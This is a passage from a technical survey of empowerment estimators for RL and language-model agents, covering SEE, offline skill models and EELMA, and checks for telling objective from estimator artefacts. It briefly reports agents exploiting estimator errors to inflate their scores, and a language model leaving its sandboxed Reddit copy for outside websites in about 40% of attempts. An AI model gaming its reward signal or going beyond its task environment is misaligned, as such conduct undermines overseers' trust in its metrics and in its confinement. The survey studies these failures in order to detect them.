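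Two earlier methods, the latent Gaussian method of Zhao and colleagues and the decoder of Mohamed and Rezende, did worse on these tasks. Both hardly moved the ant when all variables counted, and neither reliably kept the gripper near the cubes. Ji and colleagues implemented both methods themselves because no complete public code existed. Both methods also measure open-loop empowerment, using fixed lists of 100 actions for Zhao and colleagues and 30 for Mohamed and Rezende. A fixed list controls a walking ant poorly because the ant has to correct its balance constantly.

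SEE avoided the shortcut of tiny movements partly because Ji and colleagues added noise to the classifier's input states. They chose a standard deviation of 0.05 for the ant, whose real sensors don't have such noise.

Even with this noise, the potential policy hardly moved in the ant task when Ji and colleagues scored all 42 variables and trained the classifier only on pairs that begin at the switch state. The classifier and the skills settled on small perturbations that gave high information values. Training only on these pairs caused much less trouble when only the ball or the cubes were scored. It also follows the definition of empowerment most closely, since empowerment is conditional on the starting state. The default version for the continuous tasks adds pairs that begin partway through a skill, which gives the classifier more varied examples.

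The number of scored variables may explain the difference. Suppose each skill shifts one variable by a different amount, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across skills. With noise of 0.05 in the outcome, the shift carries 0.03 bits of information about the skill. If each skill instead shifts all 42 variables by that amount, the classifier can average out the noise, and the information rises to 0.71 bits. An ant can also move its own joints slightly at any time, but it has to walk to the ball before it can move it.

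Changing the form of the classifier had a similar effect. Ji and colleagues replaced the difference $\phi(s_+)-\phi(s)$ with a network that could compute any function of the two states. A more flexible classifier should give a tighter bound, and the estimated empowerment did rise in the ant task, but the behaviour got worse. When only the ball counted, the skills barely moved it, and over all of training the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares instead of 539.

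So a higher estimate of empowerment came with less movement. The wide-ranging skills in the default version are due in large part to the restricted classifier, which can't easily reward a twitch. Whether exact empowerment would favour twitches depends on which differences the agent can sense. The noise and the restricted classifier both substitute for knowing which differences those are.

### Crafter

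Ji and colleagues scored only 12 of the 1,345 variables the agent observes in Crafter, the contents of its inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because full control over these would include skills that lower the agent's health. The potential policy ran for the first 100 steps of each episode, then a skill ran for up to 900 more.

After about a billion training steps, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode. The best earlier intrinsic exploration method unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The SEE agent's estimated empowerment also rose during training. Ji and colleagues averaged both SEE figures over five training runs and evaluated each run in 128 random worlds.

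In Crafter, the classifier also trains on extra trajectories that the billion steps don't include. To generate them, the program copies a game in progress and starts new skills from the copy. This adds 0.9 simulated steps for every counted one and requires a game that can be copied.

Choosing the inventory also favours achievements, because most of Crafter's achievements involve collecting, making or placing something, which changes the inventory. An agent with wood and a crafting table can produce more different inventories than one with empty hands, so empowerment over the inventory rewards gathering resources. The objective doesn't name any particular tool, but it builds in the knowledge that the inventory matters. Another exploration method might also do better with that knowledge.

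Several comparisons suggest that the achievements don't depend closely on estimated empowerment:

- With $\lambda=0$ throughout training, the agent unlocked more than 9 achievements, the highest count of all, although its reward was then not a bound on empowerment.
- With $\lambda=1$ throughout, it learned far fewer achievements and its estimated empowerment was much lower.
- When the classifier also trained on pairs from partway through a skill, the agent still had a high achievement count, but its empowerment estimates collapsed.

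The poor result with $\lambda=1$ could be a failure to explore, since an agent that never discovers a pickaxe can't learn how much control it offers. With the gradual schedule, $\lambda$ is only 0.4 after one billion of the two billion steps, and it reaches 1 after 1.6 billion. Achievements that the agent still reaches at the end of training are at least compatible with the full lower bound. But the learning rate has fallen to a fifth of its starting value by the time $\lambda$ reaches 1, and it continues towards zero, so the agent might keep old habits because it has little opportunity to unlearn them.

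The houses are harder to attribute to empowerment. They consist of plants and crafting tables that the agent has put down. Ji and colleagues report that they appear early in training, and list house building among the skills that the agent runs after the switch. If "early" means the first 600 million steps, the agent learned to build houses while $\lambda$ was still zero. The skill policy would then build them because they make a skill recognisable, rather than the potential policy seeking them out because they offer more options.

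The classifier receives only the agent's inventory, so it can't detect the house itself, only that the agent no longer has the saplings and the wood. A skill that uses up everything the agent carries is easy to tell from one that hoards items, and an agent that puts things down around itself may end up inside a ring of them. Ji and colleagues instead describe the houses as a defence against enemies, which is also possible, because an agent that dies can't continue its skill. Counts of houses with and without enemies nearby would help decide between these explanations, but the evidence for house building consists only of pictures. The main examples of houses, tool use and survival come from one training run each, and further pictures show one selected episode from each of the other four runs.

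The agent's survival behaviour is more likely to come from the objective. The agent avoids and kills zombies and skeletons even though its health isn't scored, and death ends its influence over the inventory. An agent rewarded only for staying alive also learned to survive, but it didn't learn the more complex crafting.

### Estimates from logged data

SEE chooses each skill it runs, so the skill is known. A log from somebody else's robot contains states and actions but doesn't record skills. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment from such logs without new interaction with the environment.

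Their program learns an occupancy model for each skill, which predicts where the agent would be at a random later time if it followed that skill. Let $M_z(x;s,a)$ be the probability that skill $z$ ends in state $x$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It has a recursion much like the one for path entropy:

$$M_z(x;s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[M_z(x;s',a')\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\delta_{xs}$$

Here $\delta_{xs}$ is 1 if $x$ is the present state $s$ and 0 otherwise. With probability $1-\gamma$ the process stops in $s$. Otherwise it continues from the next state $s'$ with the action $a'$. The values of $s$, $a$ and $s'$ come from a logged transition, and $a'$ comes from the skill policy, so the program can use single steps recorded under other policies to learn where a skill would lead.

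The program trains the skills to make their predicted outcomes as different as possible, with a penalty for departing from the logged actions. The estimate is the mutual information between skill and outcome, computed with the learned model. Unlike a decoder's score on fresh experience, this estimate isn't a lower bound, because it is too high if the model wrongly predicts that two skills lead to different places.

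Garg and colleagues used 50 skills with $\gamma=0.99$. If the world and the skills are both deterministic, the true information is $0.99\ln 50=3.87$ nats in every state where the skills' paths never meet, however close together the paths are. To avoid this saturation, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the actions, which range from −1 to 1. Nearby paths then overlap, so the information depends on how far apart they are.

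In a maze, the average estimate hardly changed when the action noise was varied from 0.0001 to 0.1. This is surprising if the action noise determines how far apart two outcomes must be to be distinguishable. It may be because the model represents each skill's outcomes as a Gaussian of fixed width in a learned space, which blurs nearby outcomes whatever the action noise is. A stable average also doesn't guarantee that the ranking of states stays the same.

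Garg and colleagues had no exact values to compare with, so they judged the maps by eye. Estimated empowerment was high at the junctions of a maze, low in its dead ends, and dropped sharply at the entrances to teleporters that send the agent to a random exit. In the arena with the ant and the ball, it peaked around the ball, whether the ball was off-centre or in a corner. The outcome here was the whole state, so this peak suggests that the ball can attract an ant even when the designer doesn't single it out. That makes it less certain that SEE's ant was heading for the centre rather than the ball nearby.

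The penalty for straying from the logged actions can reverse this map. In one set of logs, the ant was nearly always dribbling when it was near the ball. With a penalty ten times the usual one, every skill dribbled there too, so the outcomes no longer revealed which skill was used, and the map gave low scores exactly at the ball. An agent using these scores would avoid the ball because the logs lacked variety there, not because it had less control. If the penalty is too weak, the skills may use actions whose effects were not in the model's training data. Garg and colleagues found that the penalty had to stay within roughly a factor of ten to give good estimates.

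None of the four other estimators adapted to the same logs gave a comparable map. Some could only produce low estimates. One had 15 skills, and its estimates were close to its maximum of 3.9 bits almost everywhere. Another picked the true action from eight candidates, which limited its estimates to 3 bits.

Garg and colleagues then used their estimate to help an agent explore while it learned to reach goals. They trained a network to predict the highest empowerment anywhere on the trajectory that contains a given state and action. The agent received a bonus for actions with a high prediction, and the bonus faded to zero halfway through training. Rewarding empowered states directly might have kept the agent in them, but visiting one raises this bonus for the whole trajectory, so the agent can leave without losing it.

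The experiments covered nine combinations of task and logged data, with five training runs each. Adding the bonus improved the basic agent's results in five combinations and made little difference in the other four. It helped with both sets of logs for moving a cube, two of the three for an ant in a maze, and one of the two for the maze with teleporters. It didn't help with either set for the ant and the ball, although the map there matched expectations well.

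For each combination, Garg and colleagues tried three strengths of the bonus and reported the best. The basic agent has no such setting, so this selection slightly favours the bonus. In the ant maze where they reported results for all three, each beat the basic agent. With the cube, the weakest bonus helped only slightly and the middle one worked best.

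## Testing whether a behaviour comes from the objective or the estimator

Suppose an agent that maximises estimated empowerment keeps returning to a doorway. Exact empowerment may be highest there, the estimator may overestimate empowerment there, or the behaviour policy may keep the agent there regardless of empowerment. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to fix the horizon, the sensed variables, the noise level and the behaviour policy, and change only the estimator.

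The first checks take the least compute because they require only scores for a set of states. The later ones require running or training the agent again.

### A world with a known answer

The most direct check is to run the estimator in a world small enough for an exact calculation. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gives exact open-loop empowerment there, and the recursion over states gives path entropy. The corridor has only 243 five-step sequences, so most of the effort goes into writing the small world.

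A correlation across all states can be high even if the estimates are wrong in the few states where the agent has to choose, so it helps to count the states where a greedy agent would move to the same neighbour under the estimate as under the exact value. If the agent is drawn to a place where exact empowerment is no higher than nearby, the attraction is an artefact of the estimator. The small world should also contain whatever the reported behaviour depends on, such as keys or movable boxes, because accurate estimates in empty rooms are only weak evidence of accuracy when those objects are present.

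*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* contains an unusually detailed test of this kind. Its estimator, EELMA, works on logs of a language model that acts through text, for example in a web browser. A pretrained text encoder turns each observation and action into a list of numbers. EELMA then learns two contrastive scores. The first, $f(o,a,o_+)$, measures how well the current observation $o$ and the action $a$ fit a later observation $o_+$. The second, $f(o,o_+)$, leaves out the action. During training, each score has to pick the true later observation out of a batch of 256. The estimate is the average difference:

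$$\hat{\mathcal E}=\mathbb E\big[f(o,a,o_+)-f(o,o_+)\big]$$

With perfect training and unlimited candidates, this difference is $\ln\big(p(o_+\mid o,a)/p(o_+\mid o)\big)$. Its average is the information that the action adds about the future. With a finite batch, each score can contain an extra term, and the two extra terms may not cancel, so the estimate is not a lower bound on that information and can be negative. In one experiment, the estimate for typing a wrong password averaged −0.11 bits.

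The researchers compared EELMA with a direct estimate, which counts how often each action in each state led to each later state and uses the frequencies as probabilities. They did this in two text games:

- In a five-by-five grid with four boxes, the boxes either shut the agent in, left it a way out, or shut it in but could move. GPT-4o-mini played this game.
- In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, four disks on three rods have 81 possible arrangements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played this game.

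The rank correlation between the EELMA estimate and the direct estimate was between 0.80 and 0.94. In the grid, the EELMA estimate averaged 0.149 bits and the direct estimate averaged 0.134. In the puzzle, the averages were 0.223 bits for EELMA and 0.295 for the direct estimate. Training EELMA took about four hours on one data-centre GPU.

The direct estimate is a plug-in estimate, so it has its own upward bias. Suppose the log contains 300 futures for each arrangement of the disks, with three usual moves and 20 possible later arrangements. The bias would then be about 0.09 bits, more than the gap between the two averages in the puzzle.

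In a second test, a language model reworded the observations so that the same state appeared in many forms. The direct estimate treats each wording as a new state, and its typical error rose to 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle. EELMA's error in the grid was 0.05 bits. For the reworded puzzle, one comparison gives EELMA a root-mean-square error of 0.13 bits, but another gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits against a true average of 0.295. These results conflict unless the comparisons use different runs or weight the states differently, because a root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the difference between the averages, here 0.27 bits.

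EELMA and the direct estimate both measure the effective empowerment of the language model's existing behaviour, one action at a time, without searching for the best probing distribution. If a model in the centre of the corridor always moved right, both methods would correctly return zero, although one-step empowerment there is 1.58 bits. In EELMA's experiments, estimated empowerment in a grid game fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits when the researchers stopped asking the model to reason before acting. The game's capacity hadn't changed, because its rules were the same.

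The agreement therefore supports EELMA as a measure of how much an agent's behaviour affects its future, but validating a claim about how many options a state offers would require a comparison with capacity. The researchers did compute capacity for their games with Blahut–Arimoto, but they used it as an upper bound, to show that the models fell further below it as the games became more complex.

### Changing the horizon and the sample size

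The next check is to score the same states at several horizons. In a deterministic world where the agent can always stay put, a longer horizon never removes a reachable state, so open-loop empowerment over the final state can't fall. An estimate that falls as the horizon grows must be wrong. The score that varies only the first action fails this check in the corridor.

A researcher can also shorten the horizon until it no longer covers the supposed benefit of a behaviour. If a greedy agent still builds a shelter when it looks only three steps ahead, protection from enemies that arrive 50 steps later can't be the reason. This check doesn't work for an agent trained to maximise its total empowerment over a long period, because its policy can account for events well beyond the horizon of each score. The researcher has to recompute the scores for every new horizon, and usually has to retrain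 the estimator if it is learned.

Increasing the sample size shows whether a preference comes from undersampling. In the corridor at four steps, counting end states wrongly favours the centre, but the preference shrinks as samples accumulate:

| Random sequences per state | Average cells found from the centre | Average cells found from an end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.93 | 3.92 |
| 80 | 5.00 | 4.62 |
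| 320 | 5.00 | 4.98 |

The ranking has to stabilise, even if the values are still changing. Comparing two independent estimates with the same sample size shows how much of the ranking is due to chance. The compute needed for this check grows in proportion to the number of samples.

A ranking can also become stable as samples are added and still be wrong, because more samples don't remove the upper limit on a contrastive estimate or make a linear model include a distant wall. EELMA's estimates became stable with about half of the available trajectories, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain its results, but the method could still be biased.

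### An estimator with the opposite bias

When more data can't fix an estimator's error, one can rerun the experiment with an estimator that errs in the other direction. For instance, random sampling tends to undervalue a bottleneck, while selecting the most distinctive sequences favours places that are hard to reach. If an agent goes to the bottleneck under both methods, neither bias is likely to be the cause. If the behaviour disappears with the second estimator, at least one of the two is misleading, and an exact calculation in a smaller world may show which. This test requires a second implementation and another full run.

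The two estimators should share as few assumptions as possible. For example, two linear-Gaussian methods can agree because neither accounts for a wall. The table lists the errors to look for.

| Estimator | What it computes | Direction of bias | How cost grows | Practical horizon | Behaviour its error tends to produce or hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities of sampled paths | Path entropy or its gradient | Too low with counts; either way with fitted densities | Samples needed grow exponentially with path length | About 5 corridor steps with 200 paths | Can create a force where the exact force is zero |
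| Path weight sampling | Path entropy | None | In proportion to the horizon | 100 steps or more | No systematic error, but it needs known transition probabilities |
| Recursion over states | Discounted path entropy | Too low if it starts at zero and stops early; either way with networks | With the number of states | About 100 steps | A coarse grid can hide narrow safe regions |
| Blahut–Arimoto | Open-loop empowerment | Too low if it stops early | Exponentially with the horizon | 5–10 steps | The short horizon hides the value of preparation |
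| Counting sampled end states | Number of reachable states | Too low | In proportion to samples and horizon | 15 steps | Favours places with many routes and hides bottlenecks |
| Tree search | Number of reachable states | Too low, by uneven amounts | With the chosen budget | Tested against exact values at 4 steps | Favours branches that looked good early |
| Selecting distinctive sequences | A small repertoire of actions | Too low | With the number of rounds | 15 steps | Favours hard-to-reach ends; can't rank states |
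| Plug-in frequencies | Mutual information from counts | Too high | Samples grow with the number of sequences | 3–5 steps | Attracts the agent to noise |
| Varying the first action | Information from one action | Below empowerment, with an upward bias from counting | In proportion to the horizon | About 3 steps | Favours irreversible choices |
| Monte Carlo integration | Open-loop empowerment with Gaussian outcomes | Slightly too high | With the square of the number of sequences | 3–5 actions, each held for several steps | Held actions hide the value of rapid corrections |
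| Linear-Gaussian | Empowerment of a linearised system | Either way | One matrix column per action | 130 steps | Ignores walls and untouched objects; exaggerates unstable positions |
| Latent Gaussian | The same, in learned coordinates | Either way | Mainly with network training | 64 steps | Hides differences in noise between places |
| Action decoder | A variational lower bound | Too low on fresh data; too high if overfitted | In proportion to the horizon, plus training | 5–30 steps | Keeps the agent in familiar places or draws it to static |
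| Contrastive | Mutual information, up to a ceiling | Too low | With the square of the batch size | No fixed limit, but the information must stay below the ceiling | Hides differences between highly empowered states |
| SEE | Information between skills and outcomes | Too low with exact averages; no guarantee during early training | With the training of two policies and a classifier | 20 steps on average in Crafter | Can reward twitches or long journeys |
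| Skills from logged data | Information under a learned model | Either way | With training on a fixed log | 100 steps on average | Avoids places where the log lacks variety |
| EELMA | Effective empowerment of single actions | Either way | With the number of trajectories and training | A random later step | Hides options the agent doesn't use |

### States without control and self-consistency tests

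Attraction to noise is a common enough error to need its own check. The check adds two states in which the agent's actions have no effect, one with a screen of random static and one with a blank screen. Exact empowerment is zero in both, so a higher score for the static is an artefact of the estimator. The size of this gap helps in judging other scores. If noise alone adds 0.3 bits, a peak of 0.2 bits elsewhere on the map could also come from noise. The check requires only a few more scores. It applies only to empowerment, because randomness is supposed to raise path entropy.

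This is an example of a wider group of tests. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proposed three properties that any estimate of mutual information should have, even when nobody knows the true value. Each has a simple version for an agent:

- **Independence:** unrelated variables should have zero information. Disconnect the controls and check that the score is zero.
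- **Data processing:** processing a variable shouldn't add information. Give the agent a second copy of a sensor reading and check that the score stays the same.
- **Additivity:** two independent copies of a pair of variables should have twice the information. Let the agent control two separate copies of its world and check that the score doubles. (For a linear-Gaussian method, the power budget must double too.)

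Song and Ermon ran the tests on pairs of images, where the second image was a copy of the first with its lower rows hidden. None of the methods passed every test. The contrastive method did well on the first two but failed additivity. As they revealed more rows, its ratio fell towards 1 instead of staying at 2. A method that fits separate models to the densities was nearly perfect on additivity but did not give zero for independent variables.

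The contrastive estimator's failure is consistent with a ceiling on its estimates. With 128 candidates, a state with 64 distinct outcomes has an expected estimate of 5.6 bits. Two copies together have 12 bits of empowerment, but the estimate can't exceed 7 bits. Some methods have no ceiling but have higher variance. For one of them, Song and Ermon proved that the variance is at least $(e^I-1)/n$ once the network has learned the ideal answer, where $I$ is the true information in nats and $n$ is the number of samples. At 10 nats and 1,000 samples, the standard deviation is at least 4.7 nats.

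*DEMI* (2020) repeats the same tests on handwritten digits, on the grounds that many applications need to optimise information rather than know its exact value. *MIST* (2025) trains a network on examples to predict mutual information directly. It roughly passes the independence test but fails the other two, and its developers warn that it may not yet be reliable as a general training objective. That warning also applies to any agent that maximises such an estimate.

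These tests require a few extra runs of the estimator. They can reveal a bad estimator but can't prove that an estimator is good, since a program that always returned zero would satisfy all three properties.

### Measuring the behaviour itself

An agent trained to increase an estimate can do so by exploiting the estimator's errors, so a rising estimate isn't evidence of meaningful behaviour. Ji and colleagues therefore also measured the ant's distance from the ball, the gripper's distance from the cubes and the number of achievements in Crafter. If the estimate rises but such measures don't change, the agent may be exploiting the estimator or controlling something trivial.

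Distance to the ball can be a misleading measure. The latent Gaussian agent sometimes reached the ball and kicked it into a corner, where there was little left to control. An ant standing beside that ball would score very well on distance. Recording the ball's position as well would show that it was in a corner. Such measurements need little computation, but the researcher should choose them before seeing the results.

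In worlds with discrete states, a result from *The Geometry of Empowerment* gives another independent measurement. Suppose an agent repeatedly tries to finish in a particular state, always starting from the same place. It can draw a new skill for each attempt or keep the same one. Divide the expected number of attempts with new skills by the expected number with one skill. The average logarithm of this ratio, taken over skills and the states they reach, equals the information between skill and outcome. If an estimate of 3 bits is correct, keeping one skill therefore cuts the number of attempts to an eighth, as a geometric average. One can count the attempts without using the classifier that produced the estimate, but states that the agent rarely reaches require many attempts.

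EELMA's results on practical tasks also show why an independent record is useful. In a retail customer-service test, smaller models got higher empowerment scores because they invented many invalid tool calls, which produced varied error messages. All the models completed only 3–7% of the tasks. In a web-browsing test, Qwen2.5-32B got a high empowerment score on tasks set on a copy of Reddit, partly because it left the copy for outside websites in about 40% of its attempts. These scores aren't necessarily estimation errors, since the actions in both cases affected what the model saw next, but they undermine the claim that a high score means useful control.

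### Comparison agents and repeated runs

A random policy requires no training and shows how often a behaviour occurs without any objective. If the behaviour is equally common under that policy, empowerment isn't needed to explain it. A survival-only reward requires another full training run and shows whether staying alive is enough to produce the behaviour. If the behaviour also appears under that reward, it may be a by-product of avoiding death. Ji and colleagues ran the survival comparison in Crafter, but their main account describes it without figures.

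The comparison also needs a threshold for how large a reduction in empowerment must be to count. Yang and colleagues compared a bystander's empowerment beside a trained assistant with its empowerment beside one that acts at random, and they defined disempowerment as any reduction, however small. If they applied this definition literally, an assistant that made no difference would still seem to disempower the bystander in about half of the layouts because of sampling error. Four of their eight reported rates (43%, 49%, 56% and 58%) are within two standard errors of 50%. Individual layouts may still involve large losses, but we can't tell harm from chance using these four rates alone. Comparing two independent runs of the random assistant would show how large a difference chance produces.

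Finally, a behaviour may depend on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its random choices. Testing one trained agent in 128 worlds therefore doesn't replace training several agents with different seeds. If a behaviour appears in all five training runs, its true frequency could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

It helps to vary the estimator's seed separately from the agent's. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* reports three training runs of EELMA on the same web-browsing logs. GPT-4o scored higher than o3 and GPT-4o-mini in every domain in all three runs, but on the shop-administration tasks, o3 scored above GPT-4o-mini in the first run and below it in the other two. The agents' behaviour was the same in each run, so only the estimator could have changed the order of o3 and GPT-4o-mini.

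Repeating the whole experiment takes more compute than any other check. Training one assistant in Yang and colleagues' small grids takes about three minutes on a single graphics card, so training on 400 layouts with two objectives takes about 40 hours, and using five seeds for each would take 200 hours. In Crafter, each new seed requires at least a billion steps.
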